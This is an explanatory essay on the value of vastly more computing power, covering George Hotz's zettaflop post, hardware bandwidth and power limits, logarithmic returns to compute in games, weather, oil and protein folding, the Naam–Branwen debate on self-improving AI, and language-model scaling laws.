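# What one person could do with vastly more computing power, and how far compute trends can be extrapolated

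## What does it mean for one person to have vast computing power?

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic that computers can do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it far more valuable, because AI companies need enormous amounts both to build each new model and to run it for customers. The largest computers belong to companies and governments. Most individuals own a laptop and a phone, although some people in the technology industry now keep AI hardware at home, as The Information's *GPUs in the Wine Cellar* describes.

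In January 2026 the American programmer George Hotz published a blog post titled *Will I ever own a zettaflop?* A zettaflop machine performs 10^21 arithmetic operations per second. Hotz wanted one to run a million copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He imagined them searching every book in history, solving mathematical problems, writing novels and reworking code until it was perfect. He wrote that they would amount to "50,000 people working for you, all aligned with you, all answering as one".

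Hotz, who became known as the first person to unlock an iPhone, has a commercial stake in the idea. His company, Tiny Corp, sells the tinybox, an AI computer meant to stand under a desk. He also has a political motive. Around the time the company started, he told the podcast Latent Space that he feared governments would restrict access to computing for machine learning, and that he wanted to make such restrictions structurally impossible.

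The post set off a long argument on the forum Hacker News after a user submitted it there in April 2026. One commenter wrote of a "$30 million zettaflop", and another assumed a power draw of 10 megawatts per owner. Neither explained where the number came from, and the power figure would be hard to meet.

### Operations, speeds and totals

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is how many of these operations a machine performs each second. A petaflop machine performs 10^15 per second, an exaflop machine 10^18 and a zettaflop machine 10^21. Each is a thousand times faster than the one before, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A petaflop machine would need about eleven and a half days to do what a zettaflop machine does in one second.

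People use "compute" to mean both this speed and the total number of operations a job takes. For AI, the total is divided into training compute and inference compute. Training compute is all the operations used to produce a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) until it performs well. Inference compute is the operations used to run the finished model.

Quoted speeds also depend on how precisely a machine stores each number, because chips process short, less precise numbers much faster than long, precise ones. Tenstorrent (2026), a chip company, advertises a $9,999 desktop machine that runs at about 2.7 petaflops with 8-bit numbers. The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed with 64-bit numbers, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Tenstorrent's.

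By the looser standard, zettaflop machines are already on sale. *Oracle Offers First Zettascale Cloud Computing Cluster*, by Nomad76, relays the software company Oracle's announcement of a system with up to 131,072 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computing.) One zettaflop spread over that many chips is 7.6 petaflops each, which Blackwell chips reach only when they calculate with very short numbers. A buyer would need about 377,000 of Tenstorrent's desktop machines to reach one zettaflop.

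### Where the 50,000 people come from

Hotz's figures are all consistent with a single conversion rate. In the interview with Latent Space, he used "a person of compute" as a unit and set it at 20 petaflops, roughly the speed of a rack of 64 Nvidia A100 chips. At that rate, a zettaflop equals 50,000 people. Divided among a million Claudes, it gives each one petaflop, or a twentieth of a person. The post also describes the owner spending "a human year in 10 minutes", which is consistent because 50,000 people working for ten minutes would do about 8,300 hours of work, or 347 days around the clock.

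The division compares only processing speeds. Finding out whether a million copies would actually do the work of 50,000 employees would require empirical evidence.

Even the figure of a million is less certain than it looks. Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude, so this estimate uses Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose parameters anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 208 billion operations per token. If arithmetic were the only limit, a petaflop would produce about 4,800 tokens per second. If 40 tokens per second is enough for one copy, a zettaflop machine could run over 100 million copies. In practice it could run far fewer, because the chips would spend most of their time waiting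 for data.

### Why speed alone is not enough

Tiny Corp's cheapest recent machine costs $11,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Tinybox pairs an older 32-core EPYC processor with DDR4 memory*. A $30,000 machine from the company is meant to run Kimi K3 at home. According to TechRadar's *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but*, the model's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes. The machine's four GPUs have 128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for 8% of the model, and the rest is stored on solid-state drives.

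The machine must read at least 55 gigabytes of parameters to generate each token. If it read them all from its drives, it could generate about four tokens per second. Tiny Corp claims 40, which would require the GPUs to read 2.2 terabytes per second, or 86% of their memory bandwidth. That speed is possible only if the right parameters are nearly always in GPU memory already, or if the company uses some shortcut such as storing them less precisely. Nobody outside the company had tested the claim when TechRadar wrote about it.

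The arithmetic for those 40 tokens takes about 8 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of a petaflop. Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves, limits the machine's speed.

The remedy is to use each reading of the parameters for many copies at once. The first tinybox was rated at 738 trillion operations per second and could read 5.76 trillion bytes per second, so it had to do 128 operations on every byte to run at full speed. A single conversation, with parameters stored at two bytes each, needs about one operation per byte and leaves more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle. If 128 conversations shared each reading, the chips would, in theory, be fully used.

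The million Claudes would have to share parameters in this way in any case. A petaflop of first-generation tinybox hardware comes with 195 gigabytes of memory, an eighth of what Kimi K3 needs, so there is no room for each copy to have its own full set of parameters. Each copy also needs its own memory for the text it is working on, which sharing does not reduce. A zettaflop machine with the tinybox's ratio of memory to speed would have 195 million gigabytes of memory. A machine with a tenth of that memory could still be called a zettaflop machine because its speed would be the same, but it would be a much worse computer.

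Clever scheduling cannot get around a bandwidth limit. Hennessy (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that doing many things in parallel hides the delay before data arrives, since the chip can work on something else meanwhile, but does not increase the amount of data that can be moved per second. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of comments on an online forum, estimates that the largest commercial models need several terabytes of fast memory per linked group of chips, and gigawatts of hardware to serve all the customers.

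The links between chips also matter, especially in training, where chips working on different parts of the job must constantly exchange results. In the Latent Space interview, Hotz compared speeds of 600 gigabytes per second between Nvidia's specially linked chips, 60 inside a tinybox, and 0.125 over a fast internet connection. He thought one tinybox could train models of up to about 7 billion parameters, compared with about 70 billion for well-linked hardware, and he was pessimistic about training over the internet. Running a finished model requires much less data to pass between its parts, so a thousand scattered computers could run many copies of a model yet be nearly useless for training a large one.

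A zettaflop machine as efficient as the first tinybox, which drew 1,600 watts, would need about 2.2 gigawatts of electricity, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Reaching the 10 megawatts given in the Hacker News discussion would require hardware that does more than 200 times as much work per watt. Running chips at lower power helps a little. Hotz says that a GPU on half power keeps 80% of its performance, which is 1.6 times the work per watt, though the owner must then buy more chips. Enlarging the memory raises its energy use roughly in proportion, as Hennessy notes. And 10 megawatts is modest only if few people have such a machine. One commenter calculated that giving one to each of 8 billion people would take power equal to about half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

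### Repeating famous training runs

To give a sense of scale, the table shows how long three past training runs would take at 10^21 operations per second. The models are OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), and Grok 4 (2025) from Elon Musk's company xAI. The times are based on commonly cited estimates of the total operations in each run. The GPT-3 total is solid because OpenAI published it. The totals for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates and could be well off.

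| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at full use | Time at 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 5 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 5.6 hours | 13.9 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5.8 days | 14.5 days |

The last column is more realistic. Chips in a large training run sit idle while waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and hardware breaks down, so a run typically operates well below its machine's rated speed. At 40% of that speed, everything takes two and a half times as long.

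In the Latent Space interview, one of the hosts estimated that training GPT-4 took 100 person-years, with one "person" being Hotz's unit of 20 petaflops. Fifty thousand "people" would finish the training in 17.5 hours, which roughly agrees with the 13.9 hours in the table.

Tiny Corp plans to sell a container-sized machine called the Exabox for $10 million from 2027. Its developers expect that training a model of Kimi's class would take about ten weeks at 50% use, according to ServerNews' *Tiny Corp готовит «красные» и «зелёные» контейнерные ИИ-системы Exabox*. The company has not published the machine's exact speed. If the name means one exaflop, training would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, which a zettaflop machine at 50% use would finish in about an hour and 40 minutes.

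The shortest of these times are probably out of reach however good the hardware is. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, in batches of at most 3.2 million, and adjusted the model after each batch. That required at least 94,000 adjustments, made one after another. A five-minute run would leave about three milliseconds for each, during which a vast number of chips would have to finish their calculations and combine the results. Larger batches would mean fewer adjustments, but past some point the model would also learn less per token. The five-minute figure is best treated as a measure of how much arithmetic it takes to train GPT-3.

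### What the extra compute is for

The owner of such a machine could spend it in three quite different ways, and arguments about "more compute" often slide between them.

One way to use more computing power is to solve the same problem more thoroughly. A weather simulation can divide the atmosphere into smaller cells, and a chess program can look further ahead. The method stays the same and doesn't have to involve an AI model.

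Another is to train a better model, which improves what every later use can achieve but may also increase the compute each use takes. Hotz pointed out to Latent Space that training a model for longer doesn't change how much compute it takes to run, whereas a model ten times as large takes ten times as much each time. Someone with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training models and running them. On the figures above, privately repeating GPT-4's training run would occupy the whole machine for about 14 hours, leaving no compute to run copies of Claude during that time.

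The remaining option is to run an existing model for longer, or in more copies. Everything on Hotz's wish list belongs here, and this option drew the sharpest disagreement in the thread surprisetalk started. One commenter, mysecretaccount, doubted that a million Claudes would write a better novel than a hundred, or even than one, since the underlying model would be no more capable. Another, emaadm, replied that a million would not be enough. He would stream everything he saw and heard to his own server and have the copies organise his thoughts, build prototypes and throw out the bad ones while he slept. A third, supermdguy, asked what would happen if all progress in models stopped today and only the price of compute kept falling. The question is useful because it separates the benefit of more copies from the benefit of better models.

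"Gain" can mean doing a known thing faster or more cheaply, or doing something that was impossible before. Tenstorrent says that one of its chips predicts the structure of a certain protein in 49 seconds, while an ordinary processor takes 45 minutes. This is a gain of the first kind, because the chip is 55 times faster but the ordinary processor can make the same prediction. A commenter called TheOtherHobbes had the second kind in mind when he argued that people with a million Claudes would do very different things that are hard to imagine in advance, rather than more of what they do now.

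A large enough speed-up can turn the first kind of gain into the second. Training GPT-4 on a petaflop machine at full use would take more than 600 years, so no single owner could finish it. A zettaflop machine would take an afternoon. Its owner could then do something that had been impossible for them, but the world would gain only a second copy of a model that OpenAI finished in 2022 and released in 2023. A claim that vast compute would let individuals do new things may therefore mean new for the individual or new for everyone, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

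## How much does a task improve when computing power grows tenfold?

For many tasks, each tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by about the same amount. Moving from one computer to ten helps roughly as much as moving from ten to a hundred, although the second step takes ten times as many extra machines. This pattern is called logarithmic returns because performance rises with the logarithm of compute. If it holds, a person whose computing power grows a trillionfold gets only twelve equal steps of improvement.

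The broadest evidence for the pattern comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). Thompson, Ge and Manso gathered records of how much computing power people used in five fields and how good the results were, whereas most earlier economic studies measured how much organisations spent on computers.

### Five tasks over several decades

Two of the fields are the board games chess and Go. The chess records run from a 1957 program to 2019, and the Go records start in 1990. Both use Elo ratings, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%, and a player rated 242 points above has an expected score of about 80%.

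The other three fields are practical. For weather, the researchers compared the computing power of NOAA, the American weather agency, with the error in its temperature forecasts. For oil, they looked at how often BP's offshore exploratory wells struck oil, since companies use computers to turn seismic echoes into maps of the rock. For proteins, they used a regular contest in which entrants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape and receive a score from 0 to 100.

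In each field, a straight line was fitted to performance against the base-10 logarithm of compute. The slope of the line is the performance gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

| Task | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day weather forecast | error smaller by 0.33°F | 22 | 94% |
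| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| BP's drilling success | 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

Weather forecasts have improved slowly relative to the growth in computing power. NOAA's three-day forecasts missed by 5.8°F on average in 1972 and by 3.0°F in 2017, so the error roughly halved while the agency's computing power grew about a hundred-million-fold. The extra computing power was still worth paying for, because American farmers, power companies and households gain billions of dollars a year from forecasts.

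The quality of the data varies a lot. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein structure and found only five with usable figures for compute. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three, two for lack of data and one because its records looked unreliable. The chess figures measure compute by the number of positions a program examines per second, so faster code on the same chip would count as more compute.

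### Is compute the cause?

"Variation explained" is the share of the differences in performance that the fitted line accounts for. It ranges from 49% in Go to 94% in three-day weather forecasts, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute usually mattered at least as much as everything else combined. But two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other.

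In chess, for example, programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year while their computing power grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing the first number by the second gives 269 points per tenfold increase in computing power, close to the 242 in the table. The result would be the same even if all of the gain had come from better programming and none from hardware.

The researchers know about this problem and offer two reasons to read the results causally. First, people in these fields run experiments. NOAA can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours, check whether the forecast improves, and use the result to argue for a bigger computer. Second, owners have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines didn't help. These arguments make it very likely that compute improves results, but we can't use them to estimate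 by how much.

An appendix applies a stricter test, comparing changes in compute and performance from one record to the next rather than their levels. The chess estimate falls from 242 points to 93 and is barely distinguishable from zero, with compute explaining only 3% of the changes in performance. BP's estimate falls from 43 percentage points to 22. The effect on three-day weather forecasts shrinks to about two thirds of its earlier size, and the effect on forecasts four to seven days ahead is no longer reliable. The Go estimate holds up well at 209. The test is harsh because programmers may need years to exploit a new machine, but its results are much less certain than the first set.

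A better way to isolate compute is to keep the program fixed and only let it run longer. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, did this with a small neural network that plays chess by searching through possible continuations. It reached a rating of 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The three tenfold steps added 469, 189 and 137 points. Their average of 265 is close to the historical figure, but the gains shrink as the program gets stronger. Part of the decline may come from the larger runs searching many lines at once, which makes each search somewhat less useful. Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way.

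The historical figures differ from Braun's because they include better software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where compute's share includes "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Those changes were large in chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimates that better software was worth roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, and that a modern chess program on a 1994 home computer would play well enough to match Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

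Better algorithms have contributed to progress in other fields too. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that they had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware.

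Hardware and software gains can't be fully separated, because programmers use big computers to improve programs that run on small ones. John Kominek, in the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, points out that Stockfish's developers test the leading chess program on what amounts to a supercomputer, although most users run it on laptops and phones. So the gain of 242 points per tenfold increase came from hardware and software improving together over decades. Someone who suddenly got a much faster machine and ran today's programs on it should expect a gain nearer to Braun's last step.

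### Why each tenfold step adds about the same amount

Chess programs work by looking ahead. If a player has b options at each turn, there are b possible positions after one move, b² after two and b^d after d moves. (A "move" here is a single turn by one player.) A computer that can examine C positions can therefore look ahead about log C / log b moves. If the owner multiplies its speed by a factor F, the extra depth is:

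extra moves = log F / log b

With ten options per turn, a tenfold increase in compute lets a computer look one move further ahead, however fast it already was. If each extra move of foresight adds about the same number of rating points, ratings rise in a straight line while compute grows exponentially. The formula gives only the extra depth; how much that depth improves play has to be measured, and Braun's numbers suggest that the improvement shrinks at high levels of play.

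The formula also explains why a new method can help so much. In *Hardware vs Software*, michiguel quotes another member of a chess programming forum who put the effective number of options at about 40 for a program that examines everything and about 6 with alpha-beta pruning. This technique skips a move as soon as the program finds one reply that makes it worse than an alternative it has already checked, and the program still finds the same best move.

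A computer that can examine a million positions can search 3.7 moves ahead if it considers 40 options per move, and 7.7 moves ahead if pruning reduces them to 6. To search 7.7 moves ahead without pruning, it would need to be about two million times faster. The advantage of pruning also grows with computing power, because each tenfold increase adds more moves to the search when there are fewer options per move.

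Training compute, like tree search, can give logarithmic returns. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of its games.

A simple game gives the same result, an observation Jones credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as their opponent wins two thirds of the time, and a player with F times as many wins with odds of F to 1. Elo ratings define a 400-point lead as odds of 10 to 1, so the player's lead is 400 × log₁₀ F, or 400 points per tenfold increase in compute. Jones suggests that a Hex program might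 in effect have a pool of strategies whose size depends on its compute, but he says the match may be a coincidence.

Progress in chess looks linear partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 242 points, which quadruples the odds of winning, so a millionfold advantage would give odds of about 4,000 to 1. A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, notes that chess ratings rose in an almost straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, and presents this as a sign of sharply diminishing returns. Whether the return counts as small or large depends on whether the owner of the compute wants to play well or to beat someone else.

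### What a trillionfold increase buys

For other tasks, the improvement depends on how quickly the compute needed rises as the problem gets bigger. The table shows how much larger a problem someone could solve in the same time, using the same method, with a thousand, a million or a trillion times more compute.

| How the cost grows | Example | A thousand times more | A million times more | A trillion times more |
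|---|---|---|---|---|
| In line with size | Searching a pile of documents | 1,000 times larger | 1 million times larger | 1 trillion times larger |
| With the square | Comparing every item with every other | 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger | 1 million times larger |
| With the cube | Simulating a block of air in smaller cells | 10 times finer | 100 times finer | 10,000 times finer |
| Exponentially, sixfold per step | Looking ahead in chess, with pruning | 4 more moves | 8 more moves | 15 more moves |
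| Exponentially, doubling per step | Guessing a secret key | 10 more bits | 20 more bits | 40 more bits |

Vast compute helps most with tasks in the top row. Someone who can search one library today could search a trillion, which is more than exist. Hotz's wish to search every book in history belongs in this row because the work grows in proportion to the number of books.

Extra computing power helps least with the task in the bottom row, guessing an encryption key. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Modern keys commonly have 128 bits or more. If one guess took a thousand operations, the zettaflop machine that Hotz wants could try 10^18 keys per second and would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. The defender could offset a trillionfold increase in the attacker's computing power by adding 40 bits to the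 key, which would require almost no extra computation.

Jones found that the compute needed to learn perfect play at Hex rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, in tests on boards of up to 9 by 9. If the pattern continued, a trillion times the compute needed for a 9 by 9 board would be enough to learn perfect play on a board of about 23 by 23.

### Where the straight lines stop

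A line fitted to past data can't hold forever if the quantity has a limit. BP's drilling success rate is the clearest example. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, a company that succeeds 70% of the time would reach 100% with five times as much compute, and any further increase would put the predicted rate above 100%.

The BP estimate is hard to believe even for the past. The company's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase should have raised its success rate by 228 points. The estimate makes sense only alongside a second one, that drilling became harder as the easy oil ran out, lowering the success rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the same period. Thompson and colleagues removed that downward trend before fitting their line, which is why some of the success rates in their chart exceed 100%. Together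 the two estimates imply that BP's success rate fell by 66 points. Any error in the estimated trend would also affect the figure for compute.

For weather, the straight line reaches zero error after about a billionfold increase in computing power, and a trillionfold increase would make the error negative. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a curve in which each tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by about 8%. It fits the historical record almost as well, explaining 92% of the variation in its own terms against 94% for the straight line. On this curve, a trillionfold increase would still leave an error of 1.1°F. We can't tell from the existing data which curve is right, and the two differ most in the range that matters to the owner of an enormous computer.

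In games, the limit is perfect play. Jones's Hex programs improved steadily until they reached it, after which more compute could not make them better. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports the same limit for Connect Four and Pentago. Nobody knows the rating of perfect play in chess, but at Braun's highest setting, 56 of 100 games against the harder opponent ended in draws.

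Lines can also fail in the other direction, when someone finds a better method. Protein structure is the best-known example. Rosetta@home, a project that uses the spare time of volunteers' computers, works by generating many possible shapes for a protein and picking the most promising. Its researchers tested what happened when they kept the program fixed and generated more shapes. On the hardest proteins, each tenfold increase in compute added about 0.3 points to a score of about 32 out of 100. (The text of Thompson and colleagues' appendix gives a figure ten times as large as the one in its table, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

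The AI company DeepMind instead trained a neural network, AlphaFold, on protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, so that it could predict the shapes of new proteins. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's second version typically scored about 87 on the hardest proteins. The contests used different proteins, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain such a large gap. At 0.3 points per tenfold increase in computing power, Rosetta@home would have needed more than 180 such increases to close the gap, and even at the larger figure it would have needed 18.

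This jump isn't visible in the line in the first table because both versions of AlphaFold are among its five data points. Compute grew about 29,000-fold across those five systems, and the line shows all of the improvement as an effect of that growth. At the rates in the Rosetta@home table, the same growth would have added between one and four points.

AlphaFold needed a lot of compute by the standards of biology, but the most demanding of the five systems used about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, which a zettaflop machine at full speed could do in twelve seconds. Someone who owned such a machine in 2010 would have had far more compute than the task required but would still have lacked the method. Once the method existed, an ordinary processor was enough to use it, as Tenstorrent's comparison showed.

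### What more compute cannot supply

AlphaFold also depended on its training data, which included well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over several decades. No computer could have generated those structures by itself at the time, because predicting them was the unsolved problem.

Oil exploration also depends on data as well as computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of about 70% with three-dimensional seismic surveys and 30% to 35% without them. Companies needed faster computers to analyse three-dimensional surveys, but they also had to send out crews to record many more echoes. Someone with a zettaflop machine and only an old two-dimensional survey could analyse it very thoroughly but would still have too little information.

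Weather forecasting shows how quickly added compute can make a model more detailed than the available measurements. The main American model that Thompson and colleagues describe divides the atmosphere into blocks 13 kilometres across, and halving the blocks' size in each direction takes eight times the compute. A trillion times more compute would shrink them to 1.3 metres. The world has a little over 10,000 surface weather stations, or one for every 50,000 square kilometres. Satellites, ships, aircraft and balloons fill many of the gaps, but nobody measures the temperature and wind in every 1.3-metre block, so the model would have to start from guesses.

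Those guesses matter because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until they change the outcome completely. If small errors doubled every two days, halving the initial error would add two days to the useful length of a forecast, and cutting it tenfold would add less than a week. The useful length of a forecast would therefore grow with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, and faster computers reduce the initial error only if they help forecasters make better use of the observations they have. The real situation is probably worse. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones, which would put a finite limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

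In the meantime, forecasters can make good use of extra compute by running the same model 50 or 100 times from slightly different starting points. The more closely the results agree, the more confident they can be in the forecast.

### Naam and Branwen on the limits of computation

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam used limits of this kind to argue against the singularity, the idea that machines able to improve themselves would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. He made the argument in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog in early 2014.

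Naam's main example was computational chemistry, which predicts how molecules behave from the laws of physics. The field began in the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then. The problems are still hard because the compute they need rises steeply with the size of the molecule. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times the compute for a molecule twice as large. For one of the most trusted accurate methods, compute grows with the seventh power of size, so a trillion times more compute can handle molecules only about 50 times larger. Naam thought that designing intelligence was probably a similar problem, so each improvement would be harder than the last and progress would slow down rather than accelerate.

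Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied at once that the question was more like estimating the number of alien civilisations, where the answer depends on a string of unknown probabilities. The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the most detailed reply in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Branwen accepts that many problems are exponentially hard in theory, but denies that we can infer much from this about what a powerful computer could achieve in practice.

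His first reason is that people rarely need an exact answer to the hardest version of a problem. One example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities, where the number of possible routes grows much faster than the list. Researchers have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Naam had said protein folding could be exponentially hard, and a moderate-sized protein may have 10^300 possible shapes. AlphaFold doesn't go through them one by one, which would be infeasible even with a trillion times more compute.

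Branwen also argues that people can change the problem. Warehouse owners can paint lines on the floor for robots to follow instead of building robots that see as well as people. Spies who can't guess an encryption key can steal it, or break into the computer where someone reads the message. He also cites a remark about the weather, attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

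The third reason is that a small advantage can have large consequences. Branwen compares Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Komodo's rating was 476 points higher, so its expected score in a single game would be 94%. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Investors and shipping companies can also make a fortune by being 1% better than their competitors.

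In his argument about self-improvement, Naam claimed that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of the level aimed for, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could build a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen points out that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam's second post has a more careful model, in which designers with an intelligence of 1 build an AI with an intelligence of 2. Under the same squared rule, that AI builds one of 2.8, which builds one of 3.4, and so on towards a limit of 4. If difficulty rises exponentially, the limit is about 3.1.

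So Naam is right that this model has no runaway improvement. But an AI three or four times as intelligent as its designers would still change the world, and Branwen is right that improvement doesn't have to continue forever to matter. The model also assumes that the AI never gets more hardware. If its designing power is its intelligence multiplied by its compute, ten times the compute raises the limit from 4 to 40 under the squared rule, but only from 3.1 to 6.1 under the exponential one. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a unit of intelligence, but they show that the disagreement depends on how fast the difficulty rises, which neither writer knew. According to the post from Princeton CITP, it was "very plausible" that designing machines would have the same diminishing returns as chess, though nobody could be sure.

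Branwen has the stronger argument about complexity theory. Its theorems mostly concern exact answers to the worst cases, and Naam had no proof that either chemistry or intelligence requires such answers. But Branwen's replies work better for some problems than for others. Approximation helps when a nearly right answer is nearly as good, as with delivery routes. It doesn't help with finding an encryption key, because a guess with 127 of 128 bits correct doesn't decrypt the message. Changing the problem often takes access to the physical world, which compute doesn't provide. For example, nobody controls the weather yet, though von Neumann's remark about doing so dates from around 1950.

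His point about small advantages is the most relevant to a single person with a huge computer, but a slightly better chess program or trading strategy is valuable only if competitors have a worse one. Someone whose computing power grew a thousandfold while everyone else's stayed the same could win nearly every contest that depends on compute. If everyone's grew a thousandfold, chess players would all be stronger but would win as often as before, while weather forecasts would still improve by about one degree.

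## How does more computing power in training make AI models more capable?

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. Researchers measure the model's error by its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%.

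Loss falls very regularly as training compute grows, so we can estimate what someone with a million times more compute would gain. But lower loss matters only if it makes a model better at useful work, and that relationship is much less regular.

### How the scaling laws began

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and compared their losses. The loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a kind of formula researchers call a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, however large the model already was, so a millionfold increase would halve it. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they would have to flatten out before the loss reached zero.

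"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using ten times more compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens.

This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that the model and its training text should grow in proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also took much less compute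 to run.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that two choices by Kaplan's team can explain most of the disagreement. The team used small models and didn't count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. These choices looked harmless at the scale of the experiments, but they cost money for companies that used the result to plan models a hundred times larger.

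### What tenfold and millionfold increases do

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with C ≈ 6ND

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute. The factor of six arises because each token takes two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

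E is the error that no model could avoid, because even a perfect reader can't know exactly what a writer will put next. The term A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. These two terms make up the reducible error, the only part that more compute can remove. The five constants come from fitting the formula to the experiments.

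The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and rounding had made the published numbers worse. The original constants implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla, which agrees with the new constants.

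| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The exponents determine the value of extra compute. Suppose that N grows as C^a and D as C^b, where a + b = 1 because compute depends on their product. The first error term then shrinks as C^(−αa) and the second as C^(−βb). The best policy makes the two shrink equally fast, since otherwise the slower one would come to dominate. Solving for a and b gives:

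reducible error ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is −0.155 with Hoffmann's constants and −0.178 with the corrected ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports only −0.093, measured with much smaller models and different text. The table shows how much of the reducible error would remain after various increases in compute.

| Increase in compute | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues |
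|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 70% | 66% | 81% |
| Thousandfold | 34% | 29% | 53% |
| Millionfold | 12% | 9% | 28% |
| Trillionfold | 1.4% | 0.7% | 8% |

By Hoffmann's figures, each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the prediction error that more compute can still remove by about 30%. So the first increase removes the most error in absolute terms, and the twelfth removes very little.

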